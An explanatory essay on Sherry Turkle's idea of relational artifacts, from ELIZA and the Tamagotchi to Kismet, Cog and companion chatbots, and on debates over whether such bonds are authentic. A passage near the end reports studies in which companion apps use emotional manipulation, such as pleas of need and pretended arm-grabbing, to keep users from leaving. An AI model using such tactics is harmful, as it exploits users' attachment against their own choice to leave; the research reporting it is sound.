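# Sherry Turkle on relational artifacts and the authenticity of digital companions

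## What is a relational artifact?

A relational artifact is a computational object designed to appear to have states of mind and to draw its user into a relationship. The term comes from Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and licensed clinical psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who began using it around 2000 for toys and robots that displayed hunger, boredom, pleasure or distress. Her newest book, *Artificial Intimacy* (September 2026), turns to AI chatbots, according to MIT's profile page, *Sherry Turkle*.

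Turkle worked the idea out over about seven years. The main texts are:

- 2000: Turkle (2000), in *A new kind of object*, announced the concept in a short statement for the website Edge.
- 2001: The National Science Foundation (2001) granted $148,714 for two years of interviews and observation among designers, children, early adopters and the elderly. Turkle had already run pilot studies.
- 2003: Coutu (2003), in *Technology and Human Vulnerability*, interviewed Turkle for the *Harvard Business Review*.
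- 2004: Turkle (2004), in *Whither Psychoanalysis in Computer Culture?*, compared the new toys with the objects of psychoanalytic theory.
- 2006: Two joint papers appeared. Turkle, Breazeal and colleagues, in *Encounters with Kismet and Cog*, a manuscript from 2004, describe children meeting two laboratory robots. Turkle, Taggart and colleagues (2006), in *Relational artifacts with children and elders*, extended the work to old people.
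- 2007: Turkle (2007), in *Authenticity in the age of digital companions*, drew the fieldwork together and disputed a proposal by the psychologist Peter Kahn and colleagues for judging robots by human benchmarks.

Turkle's definition changed over time. In 2000 she required a relational artifact both to "recognize and respond to the affective states of human beings" and to present "affective", or emotional, states of its own. One of her own examples, the Tamagotchi, did not meet the first requirement because it could not recognize anyone's emotions. The grant abstract dropped that requirement and added that the displayed states should change with how people treat the object. By 2007 the definition was broader still: "a computational object explicitly designed to engage a user in a relationship". All three versions concern what designers make the object display and how they want the user to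 respond, and none requires it to feel anything.

### ELIZA, the forerunner

The broadest definition of a relational artifact includes ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that showed no needs. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote it to hold typed conversations, most famously in the role of a psychotherapist. It worked by matching strings of words and substituting others.

*Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024) describes how ELIZA produced its replies. The program compared each sentence with a set of templates, in which a wildcard could stand for any number of words, including none. One template consists of a wildcard, the word "you", a second wildcard and the word "me". If a user types "You hate me", the program matches it to this template and splits it into four pieces: an empty one, "you", "hate" and "me". The template's rule then prints "What makes you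 think I", the third piece and "you", so the user reads "What makes you think I hate you?" When several templates matched, ELIZA used the highest-ranked one, and when none did, it used a reply kept for that purpose. The program needed no information about what hatred is or who was typing.

ELIZA's rules were in a separate file called the script, so the therapist was only one possible character. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025), an account of restoring the original code, explains why Weizenbaum chose a therapist. He needed a setting in which ignorance would not destroy the illusion of understanding, and a psychiatrist can ask to hear about the fishing fleet in San Francisco without seeming ignorant. When the restored program ran the 1966 version of the script, it reproduced the one conversation Weizenbaum had published with that script, except in two places.

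In Turkle's example, a user types "My mother is making me angry", and ELIZA might answer "Tell me more about your family". Such replies sent the user's words back in a form that seemed consistently supportive. Weizenbaum's students were eager to chat with the program, and some wanted to be alone with it. Turkle told Coutu that they confided in ELIZA knowing that it could not empathize with them. Weizenbaum came to think this immoral. Turkle, who taught with him at MIT in the 1970s, saw ELIZA at the time as no more threatening than an interactive diary.

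Turkle counts ELIZA as a forerunner because students confided in it. In her reading, their trust came largely from distrust of people who would understand them, and had little to do with what they thought ELIZA would understand. Curiosity about a new kind of program could also explain some of this behavior. Still, the students were willing to confide in a program before anyone had built a machine designed to elicit affection. According to Turkle, ELIZA's users had to make an effort to ignore its mechanism in order to treat it as a mind, and the designers of later devices reduced that effort.

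### The toys and robots

The first relational artifact on the American market was the Tamagotchi, a plastic egg made by the Japanese company Bandai, with a creature on its tiny screen. Turkle and colleagues date its introduction to 1996, and it was a toy fad of the 1997 holiday season. It could detect only button presses. Its display had four hearts for happiness and four for hunger, all empty at the start, and the child filled them by playing with the creature and feeding it. The child also had to clean it and nurse it when it was sick. In Japan a neglected Tamagotchi died, and in some versions its owner could send it to a virtual graveyard. In the American version it became an "angel" and returned to its home planet, and the child could press a reset button to get another. Parents took over the care during school hours, so the eggs beeped during business meetings.

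The Furby, the fad of 1998–99, was a small, furry, owl-like creature with large eyes. It asked for attention and, above all, for teaching. It came out of the box speaking "Furbish" and seemed to learn English gradually, but a built-in program made the switch, whatever language the child spoke to it.

Two higher-priced toys reacted to handling. Sony's AIBO, a robot dog released in 1999, responded to noises and had sensors for touch and orientation. It made musical sounds to express different needs, and it developed a different "personality" depending on how its owner treated it. Later models used face and voice recognition to pick out a "primary caregiver". My Real Baby, which Hasbro introduced in 2000, was a robotic infant doll. Its owner had to work out from its sounds and facial expressions what it needed. Bouncing it made it happier if it was already happy, but grumpier if it was grumpy.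 It descended from Bit, a prototype built by the robotics company iRobot. In *Sit, then do the ironing*, Cornwell (2000) quotes the prototype's chief designer, Jonathan Stein, on how it cried when hungry or wet: "unless you did the right thing, it would not necessarily be satisfied".

Paro, a Japanese robot seal, went mainly to the old and the ill and was marketed as a "therapeutic robot". It could distinguish gentle stroking from rough, and it turned toward voices to simulate eye contact. The moods it displayed depended on how people treated it. Turkle studied it in nursing homes.

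The remaining two were research machines at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Cynthia Breazeal developed Kismet, a robotic head with folded-paper ears, red rubber tubing for lips, and doll's eyes with false lashes. She modeled its behavior on an infant who cannot yet talk. Kismet responded to faces and tone of voice with expressions and babble, and children tended to parent it. Brian Scassellati developed Cog, a humanoid torso with vision, touch and a sense of its own position. Cog looked toward people and copied their arm movements, and children treated it more like a playmate. Turkle and colleagues introduced 60 children to both robots in 2001.

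These devices differ enormously in sophistication, but this does not seem to have determined how attached people became. Children often told Turkle that they missed their Tamagotchis. They said their newer robots were "smarter", but the Tamagotchis had "needed" them more. Turkle calls what they missed nurturance, which means looking after something that appears to need care. In her account, nurturance produces the attachment.

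### From projection to engagement

Children have always loved dolls and stuffed animals, so Turkle has to explain how a Furby differs from them. She starts from the psychoanalyst D. W. Winnicott, who called the teddy bear or favorite blanket a "transitional object". An infant at first experiences its mother as inseparable from itself and must come to experience other people as separate. The bear helps with this transition because the infant feels it to be both almost a part of itself and its first "not me" possession. The child later leaves the bear behind, but Winnicott thought that something of the experience survives in adult life, in religion, the perception of beauty and sexual intimacy.

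A teddy bear is passive, so the child decides what it wants and how it feels. Turkle calls this projection, and for twenty years she had compared the computer to a Rorschach inkblot because people projected onto it too. A child can take Barbie to a tea party one day and punish her the next. A robot doll cries inconsolably, or calls out "Hug me!" or "It's time for me to get dressed for school!", regardless of the game the child had in mind, so the child has to work out the doll's state and respond to it. Turkle describes this change from projection to engagement as a move "from Rorschach to relationship".

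She illustrates it with remarks two children made about twenty years apart. In the early 1980s Deborah, 13, talked of putting "a piece of your mind into the computer's mind", which she said gave people a new view of themselves. In the 2003 interview a boy makes nearly the same remark. Fara, 11, said after playing with Cog that she could never tire of it, because it was "kind of like another person, like a baby". The contrast is not quite fair, because the activity had changed along with the machine. Deborah was talking about programming a computer, and Fara about playing with a robot built to look at her.

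Children also continued to project onto robots. In 2004 Turkle wrote that children's ideas of what a doll wants "don't come only" from projection when the doll is a robot. The 2007 article drops the "only" and attributes the ideas to the doll's behavior instead of projection. The earlier wording fits her evidence better. Turkle and colleagues used the phrase "Robot as Rorschach" in a heading of their own paper because aggressive children got angry with the faltering robots while gentler ones felt sorry for them. The 2007 article itself describes people as acting out both halves of the relationship. The robots added a set of demands, and the children built on those.

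Turkle told Coutu that some children tired easily of the robots because the machines were not flexible enough for their fantasies. These children preferred hand puppets.

### How children decided what was alive

Turkle's main evidence of a change is how children argued about whether a toy was alive. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget reported in the 1920s that children judged this by movement. Once a child realized that a wind-up toy did not move on its own, the child no longer considered it alive.

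When Turkle began her own interviews in the late 1970s, computer toys had made that test useless. Children who played with a tic-tac-toe machine asked whether it could think on its own. They also separated consciousness from life, allowing that a computer might be aware of itself, and of them, without being alive. Because these machines were clever, children stopped treating intelligence as what set people apart and chose emotion instead. A ten-year-old told Turkle in 1983 that when robots were as smart as people, the people would still cook the food, have the families and go to church. According to the 2000 statement, later groups of children pointed to biology, such as breathing, blood and "having real skin". The 2007 article oversimplifies the history by leaving this stage out.

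Children called the Furby "sort of alive" because they were attached to it and imagined that it might be attached to them. By Turkle's account, children had already used the phrase for the computer toys of the 1980s, but they based it on what those toys could do.

In the study behind this claim, 30 elementary school children took Furbies home. Most bonded with the toy and were convinced that they had taught it English. Turkle asked them whether it was alive. Ron, six, replied that "the Furby is alive for a Furby" and that something so smart should have arms, because it "might want to pick up something or to hug me". Katherine, five, said that she loved her Furby and that it was "more alive than a Tamagotchi because it sleeps with me", which she said it liked to do. Jen, nine, guessed that her Furby was alive because she really liked taking care of it. But it did not need to eat, so she called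 it "as alive as you can be if you don't eat". She thought it was more alive than an owl, because it knew more and you could talk to it, but not "an animal kind of alive", because it needed batteries.

Turkle concludes that the children answered in terms of feelings, not what the Furby could do. Katherine's answer supports this, but Ron's and Jen's only partly do. Ron reasons from the toy's smartness, and Jen weighs food, knowledge, speech and batteries much as a child of the 1980s might have. The 2007 article shortens all three answers and omits Jen's mentions of an owl and batteries, presenting her only as a girl who likes to look after her Furby and finds it comforting to talk to. The full interviews suggest that emotional attachment was added to the older tests of life without replacing them. This is a weaker claim than the one in Turkle's later book *Alone Together*, in which, according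 to a review in American Scientist, children's idea of being alive has come to center on "an object's seeming potential for mutual care".

The children's behavior is better evidence of attachment than their definitions are. When the Furbies began to break, most of the children refused a replacement and wanted their own Furby "cured". Turkle argues that the toys had made them feel like successful parents, who would not "turn in" a sick baby. But she gives no exact count of the refusals and no comparison with children who had taken home an ordinary stuffed animal. A child may refuse a substitute for a worn-out teddy bear just as firmly, so the refusals show that the children were attached to their Furbies, but not that the Furby's requests for care caused the attachment.

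## Why do people treat a machine as if it cared about them?

Turkle's explanation of attachment to machines begins with cues, which her 2007 article lists as eye contact, following a person's movements around a room, and a friendly gesture that acknowledges someone's presence. When a machine gives these cues, people respond to it as if it were a creature aware of them. They want to nurture it, and looking after it attaches them to it. With the wish to nurture comes what Turkle calls "the fantasy of reciprocation": people want the machine to care about them in return, and some believe that it does.

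Turkle's *Diary* (2006), an essay for the London Review of Books, quotes a case that follows nearly this order. A 74-year-old Japanese woman took part in a year-long study with Wandukun, a furry robot resembling a koala. She looked into its "large, brown eyes", fell in love, and "swore to protect and care for the little animal". She said she had been lonely for years, so the robot's eyes may not have been the only cause.

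Turkle calls the cues "Darwinian buttons" because, in her view, people evolved in surroundings where they never had to tell a real relationship from a simulated one. She took a few years to settle on the name. In 2003 she told Coutu that evolution "has clearly programmed us" to treat things with these abilities as sentient. The 2007 article credits "Darwinian buttons" to the 2004 article on psychoanalysis, but there Turkle wrote of "emotional buttons (think of them perhaps as evolutionary buttons)", and the word "Darwinian" does not occur in that passage or the pages after it. It appears in two texts from 2006, *Diary* and Turkle's answer to the website Edge's question *What Is Your Dangerous Idea?* By 2007 Turkle had dropped the "perhaps", though she had offered no new evidence about evolution.

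### Nurturance as the "killer app"

Turkle writes that in bonding with computers "nurturance is the 'killer app'", which she defines as an application that can eliminate its competitors. She means that people become more attached to a machine they have to care for than to one that is merely clever. When the machine signals a need and its owner meets it, the machine thrives and seems to pay attention to the owner. The owner then feels responsible for its success and closer to it.

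Turkle's best example is the Tamagotchi, whose maker, Bandai, encouraged this sense of responsibility. Its website warned that a neglected pet might grow up "mean or ugly" and asked children what kind of "virtual caretaker" they would be. The example supports her claim about nurturance, but a Tamagotchi could not look at anyone or follow anyone around a room, and such cues are supposed to start the process. Turkle may therefore be describing two separate routes to attachment, one that starts with signs of awareness and one that starts with a request for care.

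### Children with Kismet and Cog

Turkle and colleagues ran the study with the most detail on both routes at MIT in the summer of 2001. They recruited 60 children through summer programs and community organizations, inviting families to a study of what children think about robots. Most children met only one of the two robots. Each child had about 20 minutes "alone" with it, though at least one clinical researcher and one roboticist were present. Afterwards a researcher asked, among other things, whether the robot was alive and could be a friend. The children then joined a group session of about half an hour. The abstract of the 2004 draft gives their ages as 8 to 13, but the draft describes several children of five, six and seven, so the 2007 article's range of 5 to 13 is probably right.

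The robots often malfunctioned. Kismet at times had trouble hearing, speaking or tracking eyes, and one of Cog's arms did not work all summer. These failures let the researchers watch what children did when the cues failed. Most kept trying. They decided that Kismet was deaf, ill, shy, asleep or too young to understand. Chi, six, was sure that it was speaking Korean, a language he did not know. Eugene, eight, said it was "sleeping with his eyes open just like my dad does". He later coaxed it repeatedly to say "I love you" and looked ready to cry when it stayed silent. When it next made a sound, he decided that it had said the words. Jonathan, also eight, had older brothers who beat him up. When Kismet stopped talking to him, he concluded that it liked them better.

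Turkle and colleagues argue that these excuses protected the children's sense that the robots cared about them. The excuses also show how much of the relationship the children supplied themselves. After a roboticist told six-year-old Samantha that Kismet was having technical problems, Samantha sang "Happy Birthday" to it, fed it a clay cake, asked whether the cake was good and answered "Yep!" on its behalf. This looks much like playing with a doll. In *Diary*, Turkle claims that people's experience of these relationships has very little "as if" about it, whereas ELIZA's users had talked to the program as if it were a person. The study cannot settle whether she is right, because the researchers did not try to find out whether a child like Samantha believed that Kismet enjoyed the cake or was pretending.

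Some children grew angry. Adam, six, told Kismet to "shut up!" and forced a metal object and a toy caterpillar into its mouth. Jerome, 12, covered its cameras, ordered it to speak and pushed his pen into its mouth. Neither boy lost interest, and both behaved as though someone were ignoring them. So a child can respond to a robot as a creature without wishing to nurture it. Turkle told Coutu that some children tired of robots whose apparent needs left no room for the children's own fantasies, and that these children would still choose a simple robot over a complicated one. A robot that appears to need something seems to attract some children and put off others, and Turkle does not say how many children reacted each way.

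To demystify Cog for 30 of the children, its developer, Brian Scassellati, explained how the robot worked after the first play session. He showed them the computers that ran it and the monitors that displayed images from its cameras, then let them control it themselves. The researchers had expected this to change how sentient Cog seemed. According to the 2007 article, within minutes the children were again treating Cog as a playmate and competing for its attention. Blair, nine, had first called Cog alive because it moved on its own. After controlling it herself, she said it felt more alive, "maybe because this time I got to move it". A few children had seen the robots as machines from the beginning, and the explanation strengthened that view.

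Turkle compares the demonstration to seeing a scan of a friend's brain, which does not stop anyone from treating the friend as a person. A simpler explanation for part of the result is that Scassellati's monitors showed the children that Cog detected them. Blair was excited to work out that the robot was looking at her because of her bright red shirt. The session may have removed some of the mystery while confirming what mattered most to the children, that Cog was responding to them.

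Turkle and colleagues call the work "not experimental, but exploratory and qualitative". They had no comparison group that met a robot with its eyes covered, for example, and they describe the effect of the demonstration without measuring it. The study shows that many children quickly became fond of the robots and that half an hour of explanation did little to change this, but not which feature of the robots was responsible.

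### Breazeal's attachment to Kismet

Cynthia Breazeal knew Kismet's mechanism better than any of the children did, and she became attached to it anyway. She had led its design team, programmed it and tutored it. When she finished her doctorate, Kismet had to stay in the laboratory that had paid for it. A ten-year-old who overheard graduate students discussing this objected, "But Cynthia is Kismet's mother." In the 2004 article, Turkle reports that Breazeal described "a sharp sense of loss" and felt that building a new Kismet would not be the same.

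Turkle considers Breazeal one of the first adults to have grieved over separation from a robot she had nurtured. The case suggests that technical knowledge does not prevent attachment, but it is weaker evidence that nurturing a robot causes it. Breazeal had also built the robot, Kismet, as part of her doctoral research, and an engineer might miss such a machine even if it had never seemed to need care.

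### Experiments on eyes

Breazeal designed Kismet to make people want to nurture it. She used the "baby scheme", a set of infant features such as big eyes and a round head that tend to make people tender and protective. A child who met Kismet saw an infant's face, heard babble and felt watched at the same time. Experiments can vary these cues separately.

The best evidence for an inborn response to eye contact comes from newborns. *Spectator to a Meeting of Minds* cites studies in which they looked longer at faces looking at them than at faces looking away. Learning seems unlikely to explain a preference that appears so early. But the preference concerns attention to human faces, and Turkle's argument also needs to explain why attention would lead people to treat something as if it cared about them.

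A robot's gaze also changes how people respond to it. *Perception Is All You Need* (2026) reviews two decades of research in which robots' gaze consistently made children more engaged with them. In one experiment, researchers gave a robot an eye that could switch between a hollow and a bulging surface. Adults rated the robot as warmer and more attentive with the surface that seemed to meet their gaze.

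*The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness* (2025) tested the baby scheme by showing people eight versions of a robot's face that varied in eye size, eye shape and brow width. Participants trusted round eyes more than narrow ones, but larger eyes did not by themselves make the robot seem more trustworthy. This is only indirect evidence, because trusting a robot is not the same as wanting to nurture it.

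In *Autonomic and facial electromyographic responses to watching eyes*, Chen, Helminen and colleagues (2024) found that two bodily responses to human eyes depended on whether people believed they were being watched. The button metaphor, by contrast, suggests that the cue works whatever the person believes. The researchers measured skin conductance and heart rate while participants looked at someone whose gaze was either direct or averted. Direct gaze produced stronger responses only when participants felt that the other person was watching them. Gaze direction made no difference when they believed the person could not see them or when they were watching a recording. Eye tracking showed that participants looked at the face in much the same way in all three conditions.

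If this carries over to robots, people respond to eye contact partly because they take it as evidence that something is watching. That would fit the children's behavior after the Cog demonstration, since they had just learned that its cameras could see them. "Button" would also be a poor name for the cue, because the response would depend on what people think is behind the eyes.

### Experiments on expressed need

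In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people interacted with a robot and could then choose whether to switch it off. The robot behaved either like a person or like a machine, and then either objected to being switched off or stayed silent. People were more likely to leave it on when it objected, which is fairly direct evidence that a machine's expressed wish affects what people do. But they hesitated longest when the machinelike robot objected, whereas Turkle's account suggests that the sociable robot would affect them more. A spoken objection is also a request, so people may have complied out of politeness or surprise.

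Companion chatbots now make such appeals routinely. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, collected 1,200 replies to goodbyes from six apps, using an AI model to write the user's side of each conversation. In five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving. About a fifth of these implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. The sixth, the wellness app Flourish, never used emotional pressure.

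The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each chatted for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie, said goodbye and received one of six randomly chosen replies. Participants could leave or go on chatting. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The neutral goodbye was worded differently in this experiment.

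| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed (seconds) | Average messages sent | Intention to quit the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Plea of need ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
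| Hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |

The plea of need worked, but it was the least effective of the five tactics. Arousing curiosity kept people more than twice as long and did not make them want to quit. Guilt did not explain any of the effects. Among those who kept writing after the plea, just over half replied politely and about a fifth objected to it. Many of these people seem to have treated Jessie as someone they owed good manners, which supports the early part of Turkle's chain. But there is little sign that they wanted to look after Jessie.

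This is still not a fair test of nurturance, because a Tamagotchi's owner cared for it over days or weeks, while Jessie was a new acquaintance. De Freitas and colleagues themselves expected guilt to require a closer relationship. They found no difference between five-minute and 15-minute conversations, but they tested this only with the curiosity tactic.

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, has since made an argument close to Turkle's, using a distinction from attachment theory, the branch of psychology that studies close bonds. The attachment system leads people in distress to seek comfort from others, and the caregiving system leads them to comfort others who seem distressed. In Turkle's account, nurturance starts with caregiving and leads to attachment. De Freitas argues that AI companions engage both systems, so a user who leaves a companion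 gives up a source of comfort and also abandons something that appears to need them.

De Freitas presents the goodbye research as direct evidence for this, but that seems too strong because guilt explained none of the results in the experiment. The theory does predict that a chatbot's pleas that it needs people should keep them in the conversation longer if experimenters have first made them more attached to it. Testing that prediction would be a better test of Turkle's claim.

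### Chatbots without eyes

A text chatbot cannot make eye contact or follow anyone around a room, so these cues cannot explain why people become attached to one. Turkle also uses a broader version of her theory. Writing about ELIZA in 2007, she says that a machine pushes our Darwinian buttons when it "shows interest in us". This version covers chatbots, but it is harder to refute, since almost any program that responds to what a user says could seem interested.

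Older experiments support the idea that words can be enough to make people respond socially to a machine. Turkle and colleagues cite work from the 1990s by Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and others, in which people adjusted their responses to avoid hurting a computer's "feelings", even though this contradicted their own beliefs about computers. Nass and Moon proposed that people respond socially by default to anything that uses language and reacts to what they have just done.

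In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make its responses more or less relationship-seeking. The more strongly relationship-seeking versions showed more personality and humor, simulated emotion, claimed experiences of their own, disclosed more about themselves and signaled more interest in the user.

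Relationship-seeking versions of the model made people sadder when conversations ended than versions that avoided a relationship, by about six points on a 100-point scale. People also felt about ten points more understood. So simulated social behavior can cause some attachment without a face or a body. Attachment peaked at a moderate setting, however, and was lower at the strongest one. The behavioral evidence was less clear. At the end of the month, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the model, but on average the relationship-seeking versions received no more goodbyes than the others.

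The experiment does not isolate the effect of need, because Kirk and colleagues changed several cues together. People who discussed personal and emotional topics came to rely on the model nearly nine points more than those who discussed politics, while the effect of relationship-seeking behavior on reliance was only about three points.

Turkle emphasizes that people become attached to machines by caring for them, but people may also become attached by receiving care. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes earlier research by Xie and Pentina, who found that distressed and isolated people could become attached to Replika, a companion chatbot, when it gave them emotional support and a sense of security. A person can become attached this way without thinking that the chatbot needs anything.

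A machine's expressions of need could still add to a person's bond with it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, identifies responsiveness, continuity between conversations and the appearance of an inner life as parts of the relationship. It advises designers not to suggest that the AI has needs the user must satisfy. This is a sensible precaution, but experiments so far give better evidence for the effect of attentive conversation than for that of expressed need.

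The user's wish for company may matter as much as anything the machine does. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), which assigned people to use Replika or play games for three weeks, hypothesized that those who most want to connect socially will see the chatbot as more human. On that view, the same cue could strongly affect a lonely person and barely affect someone else.

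## Why did Turkle call these relationships inauthentic?

Turkle accepts that people's feelings for robots are real. She disputes whether a bond with something that feels nothing should count as a relationship, and her 2007 article makes three different claims about this:

- A conceptual claim: words such as trust, caring and love belong to relationships in which both parties can feel these things, and the robots she studied felt nothing.
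- A cultural claim: people care less than they used to whether the other party is alive or feels anything.
- A moral claim, which Turkle puts as a question: attachments based on the fiction that a machine cares may feel good and yet be "bad for us as moral beings".

A person could agree that a robot cannot love anyone and still see no harm in loving it. Whether people have stopped caring about authenticity is a separate, factual question that experiments can help answer.

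Joseph Weizenbaum's objection to ELIZA contained an early version of all three claims. According to Turkle, he thought that confiding in a psychotherapist requires human understanding. ELIZA could not understand the stories people typed, so he thought it could gain their trust only through trickery. It also disturbed him that people did not seem to mind, as if telling their stories were enough. The charge of trickery is the weakest part of his objection because the students knew they were typing to a program, and if nobody had deceived them, it is less clear what was wrong. Turkle herself had compared ELIZA to a diary, and few people think it immoral to confide in one. By 2007 she was more worried because designers had begun to build machines specifically to make people feel understood.

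### The dispute over benchmarks

Turkle was answering a proposal for measuring success in building humanlike robots. In *What is a human?*, Kahn, Ishiguro and colleagues (2007) observed that computer scientists can test a new database against a standard set of data and queries, while robot designers had nothing comparable for the psychological side of their work. Kahn and colleagues proposed nine "psychological benchmarks": imitation, creativity, privacy, autonomy, reciprocity, social convention, a robot's moral value in its own right, its moral responsibility for what it does, and authenticity of relation. Each is a fundamental aspect of human life that researchers could study through experiments.

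On reciprocity, they ask whether people's give-and-take with a robot can have the same form as their give-and-take with each other. They cite a study in which 80 preschool children played with the robot dog AIBO and with a stuffed dog. The children tried to get a response from AIBO 683 times, for example by putting a ball in front of it and saying "Kick it!", but from the stuffed dog only 180 times. Turkle's Furby study lacked this kind of comparison, which supports her view that children engage with a robot differently. On moral accountability, they cite interviews in which 21% of computer science students consistently held computers responsible for errors such as giving a cancer patient too much radiation.

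Both results describe what people expected or believed. Turkle objects that such benchmarks measure only what people think the machine feels, judging by how a person or animal that behaved the same way would feel. She compares them with a definition by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who called AI the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. This definition does not imply that the machine is intelligent. Likewise, calling a robot caring should mean only that its behavior would count as caring in a person. But people forgot the "if" in Minsky's definition and began to talk about AI programs as though they had an inner life, and Turkle expected the same to happen with robots.

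Kahn and colleagues had already distinguished what a robot is from what people take it to be, and described four possible combinations of the two. In the one closest to Turkle's worry, a robot cannot become human, but people believe it is human and act accordingly. They said their benchmarks concerned the psychological side of this distinction. Turkle attributes to them the view that robots will clearly be able to achieve authenticity without sentience, but they treated this as an open question.

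Turkle's real disagreement with Kahn and colleagues is about their ninth benchmark, authenticity of relation. It draws on the philosopher Martin Buber's distinction between an "I-You" relationship, in which a person meets another with their whole being, and an "I-It" relationship, in which a person treats the other as a thing to analyze and use. Kahn and colleagues suggest that if robots are like people "at least from the psychological perspective", people might be able to have I-You relationships with them. Turkle's warning applies here because this argument uses how a robot seems to a person to draw a conclusion about what kind of relationship they have. An experiment could show that people feel a robot has met them as a "You", but not that it has. Buber's work offers Turkle uncertain support, however, because he allowed partial forms of the I-You relationship with animals and even with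 plants, which cannot reply.

### Must both sides feel something?

Turkle writes that people have traditionally reserved words like love for relationships "where all parties were people". This is too narrow, since people have long loved their dogs. PJ Patella-Rey complained on the sociology blog Cyborgology in 2018 that Turkle never defines authenticity systematically. She comes closest in *Alone Together* (2011), where she says that authenticity follows from "the ability to put oneself in the place of another" and to relate to the other through "a shared store of human experiences". People can do this because they "are born, have families, and know loss and the reality of death".

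Patella-Rey finds two other meanings of authenticity in the same book: being yourself without performing, and being with others without a device in between. Patella-Rey also suspects that Turkle chose the word because readers already assume that anything inauthentic is bad. The 2007 article has a similar problem, since authenticity there can mean that an emotion is felt, that a museum animal is alive, or that a magnifying glass really belonged to Darwin.

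The definition in *Alone Together* also changes the argument. In 2007 Turkle left open whether robots could ever "deserve" the feelings people have for them. That makes sense if the problem is that today's robots feel nothing. But in 2011 she ruled out any robot, "however sophisticated", because it would not have been born or grown up in a family, which would be true even of a robot that had feelings. The 2007 position is easier to defend. It doesn't need the word "authenticity", only the claim that each party in a relationship must be able to feel something for the other.

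Put this way, Turkle's claim requires only that a companion have feelings, so the objection that pets do not understand their owners does not defeat it. Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, argues that a pet can be a real companion because it has experiences of its own. A dog does not understand its owner's divorce, but they both experience their walk together, whereas AIBO experiences nothing.

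Paid carers are a harder problem for Turkle's view. Slee (2012), in *Alone Together II*, points out that personal trainers and massage therapists use the language of caring while just doing a job, and asks why a robot's comfort is any worse. Turkle's best answer is that people who refuse to engage with us are at least capable of it, so when they disappoint us, we are disappointed about "genuine potential", which a robot lacks. But potential that is never realized seems a poor substitute for care, and it is not obvious why a patient should value it.

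One reason comes from Turkle's former colleague Richard, who was severely disabled by a car accident and needed nursing help almost all the time. When Turkle discussed the article with him, he first said that anyone in his position who was looking for a robot was really looking for a person and could not find one. Then he made a strong case for robots. At his rehabilitation center, some aides had hurt him through lack of skill and others on purpose. One had pulled him by the hair, and another had dragged him by his tubes. He said a robot would never do that, but the person who dragged him "had a story. I could find out about it."

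According to Turkle, Richard preferred the sadistic aide to the robot, though he would not have wanted his life endangered. Being with a person, even a cruel one, made him feel that he was still alive and that his life had a certain dignity. This explains why the mere potential for understanding might matter. The aide showed him no understanding, but Richard could still try to understand the aide. However, this is one man's testimony, and he was comparing aides he had known with robots still in development. Another patient treated the same way could reasonably choose the robot.

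The philosopher John Danaher questions whether anyone can apply Turkle's test. In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), he argues that robots can plausibly be our friends even in the most demanding sense, which goes back to Aristotle. His earlier version of the argument, a 2017 essay for the technology think tank IEET, lists four conditions for such a friendship: the friends share values and interests, present themselves honestly, see each other as equals and spend time together in varied circumstances. Critics say that a robot without an inner life cannot share values or be honest about itself. Danaher replies that we have no access to a human friend's inner life either and can only go by the friend's performance, so we would have no good reason to treat a robot differently if it performed equally well.

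One reply is that behavior is only evidence of friendship, and people want the friendship itself. Danaher's own essay suggests as much, because he says that discovering lies is much worse in a friendship of this kind than with a tennis partner. If performance were all that mattered, a flawless liar would be a true friend. We also have evidence beyond performance, since other people have bodies and histories like ours, which is a reason to think their behavior comes from feelings like ours. Anyone who knows that the Furby's makers programmed its switch to English has no reason to think it learned anything. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?* makes a related point against Jecker, another defender of AI friendship, who seems to assume that AI can be caring and kind when this is what is in dispute.

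Danaher's argument is more persuasive for a future machine whose workings leave it unclear whether it feels anything, but Turkle left that case open in 2007. He also makes a more modest point, that a one-sided relationship can still be worth having for its pleasure or usefulness. This is compatible with the conceptual claim that a robot cannot love its owner.

### Do people still care whether anyone is there?

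Turkle's best-known evidence for the cultural claim comes from an exhibition about Darwin in New York, which she visited with her 14-year-old daughter in November 2005. A live Galapagos turtle lay motionless in a cage at the entrance. "They could have used a robot," her daughter said. Turkle began asking other visitors whether they cared that the turtle was alive. A 10-year-old girl would have preferred a robot because the turtle's water looked dirty. A 12-year-old thought live turtles were unnecessary "for what the turtles do". This upset her father, who said the whole point was that they were real. Several children thought the museum would not need to tell visitors if it used a robot. In her 2006 essay for Edge, Turkle predicted that authenticity in the traditional sense would become "a vestige of another time".

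The children's answer about the turtle is weak evidence for such a large claim. The children were judging an exhibit, and their answer was sensible for an animal that did not move. It does not show whether they would accept a robot as a friend. Turkle also does not say how many people she asked, and she had no answers from earlier generations to compare with the children's.

Turkle's other examples are more relevant. A graduate student told her that she would trade in her boyfriend for a "sophisticated Japanese robot" if it produced "caring behavior". But the student also said that she would gladly create "the illusion that there is somebody really with me", so she still wanted to feel that somebody was there, even if it was an illusion.

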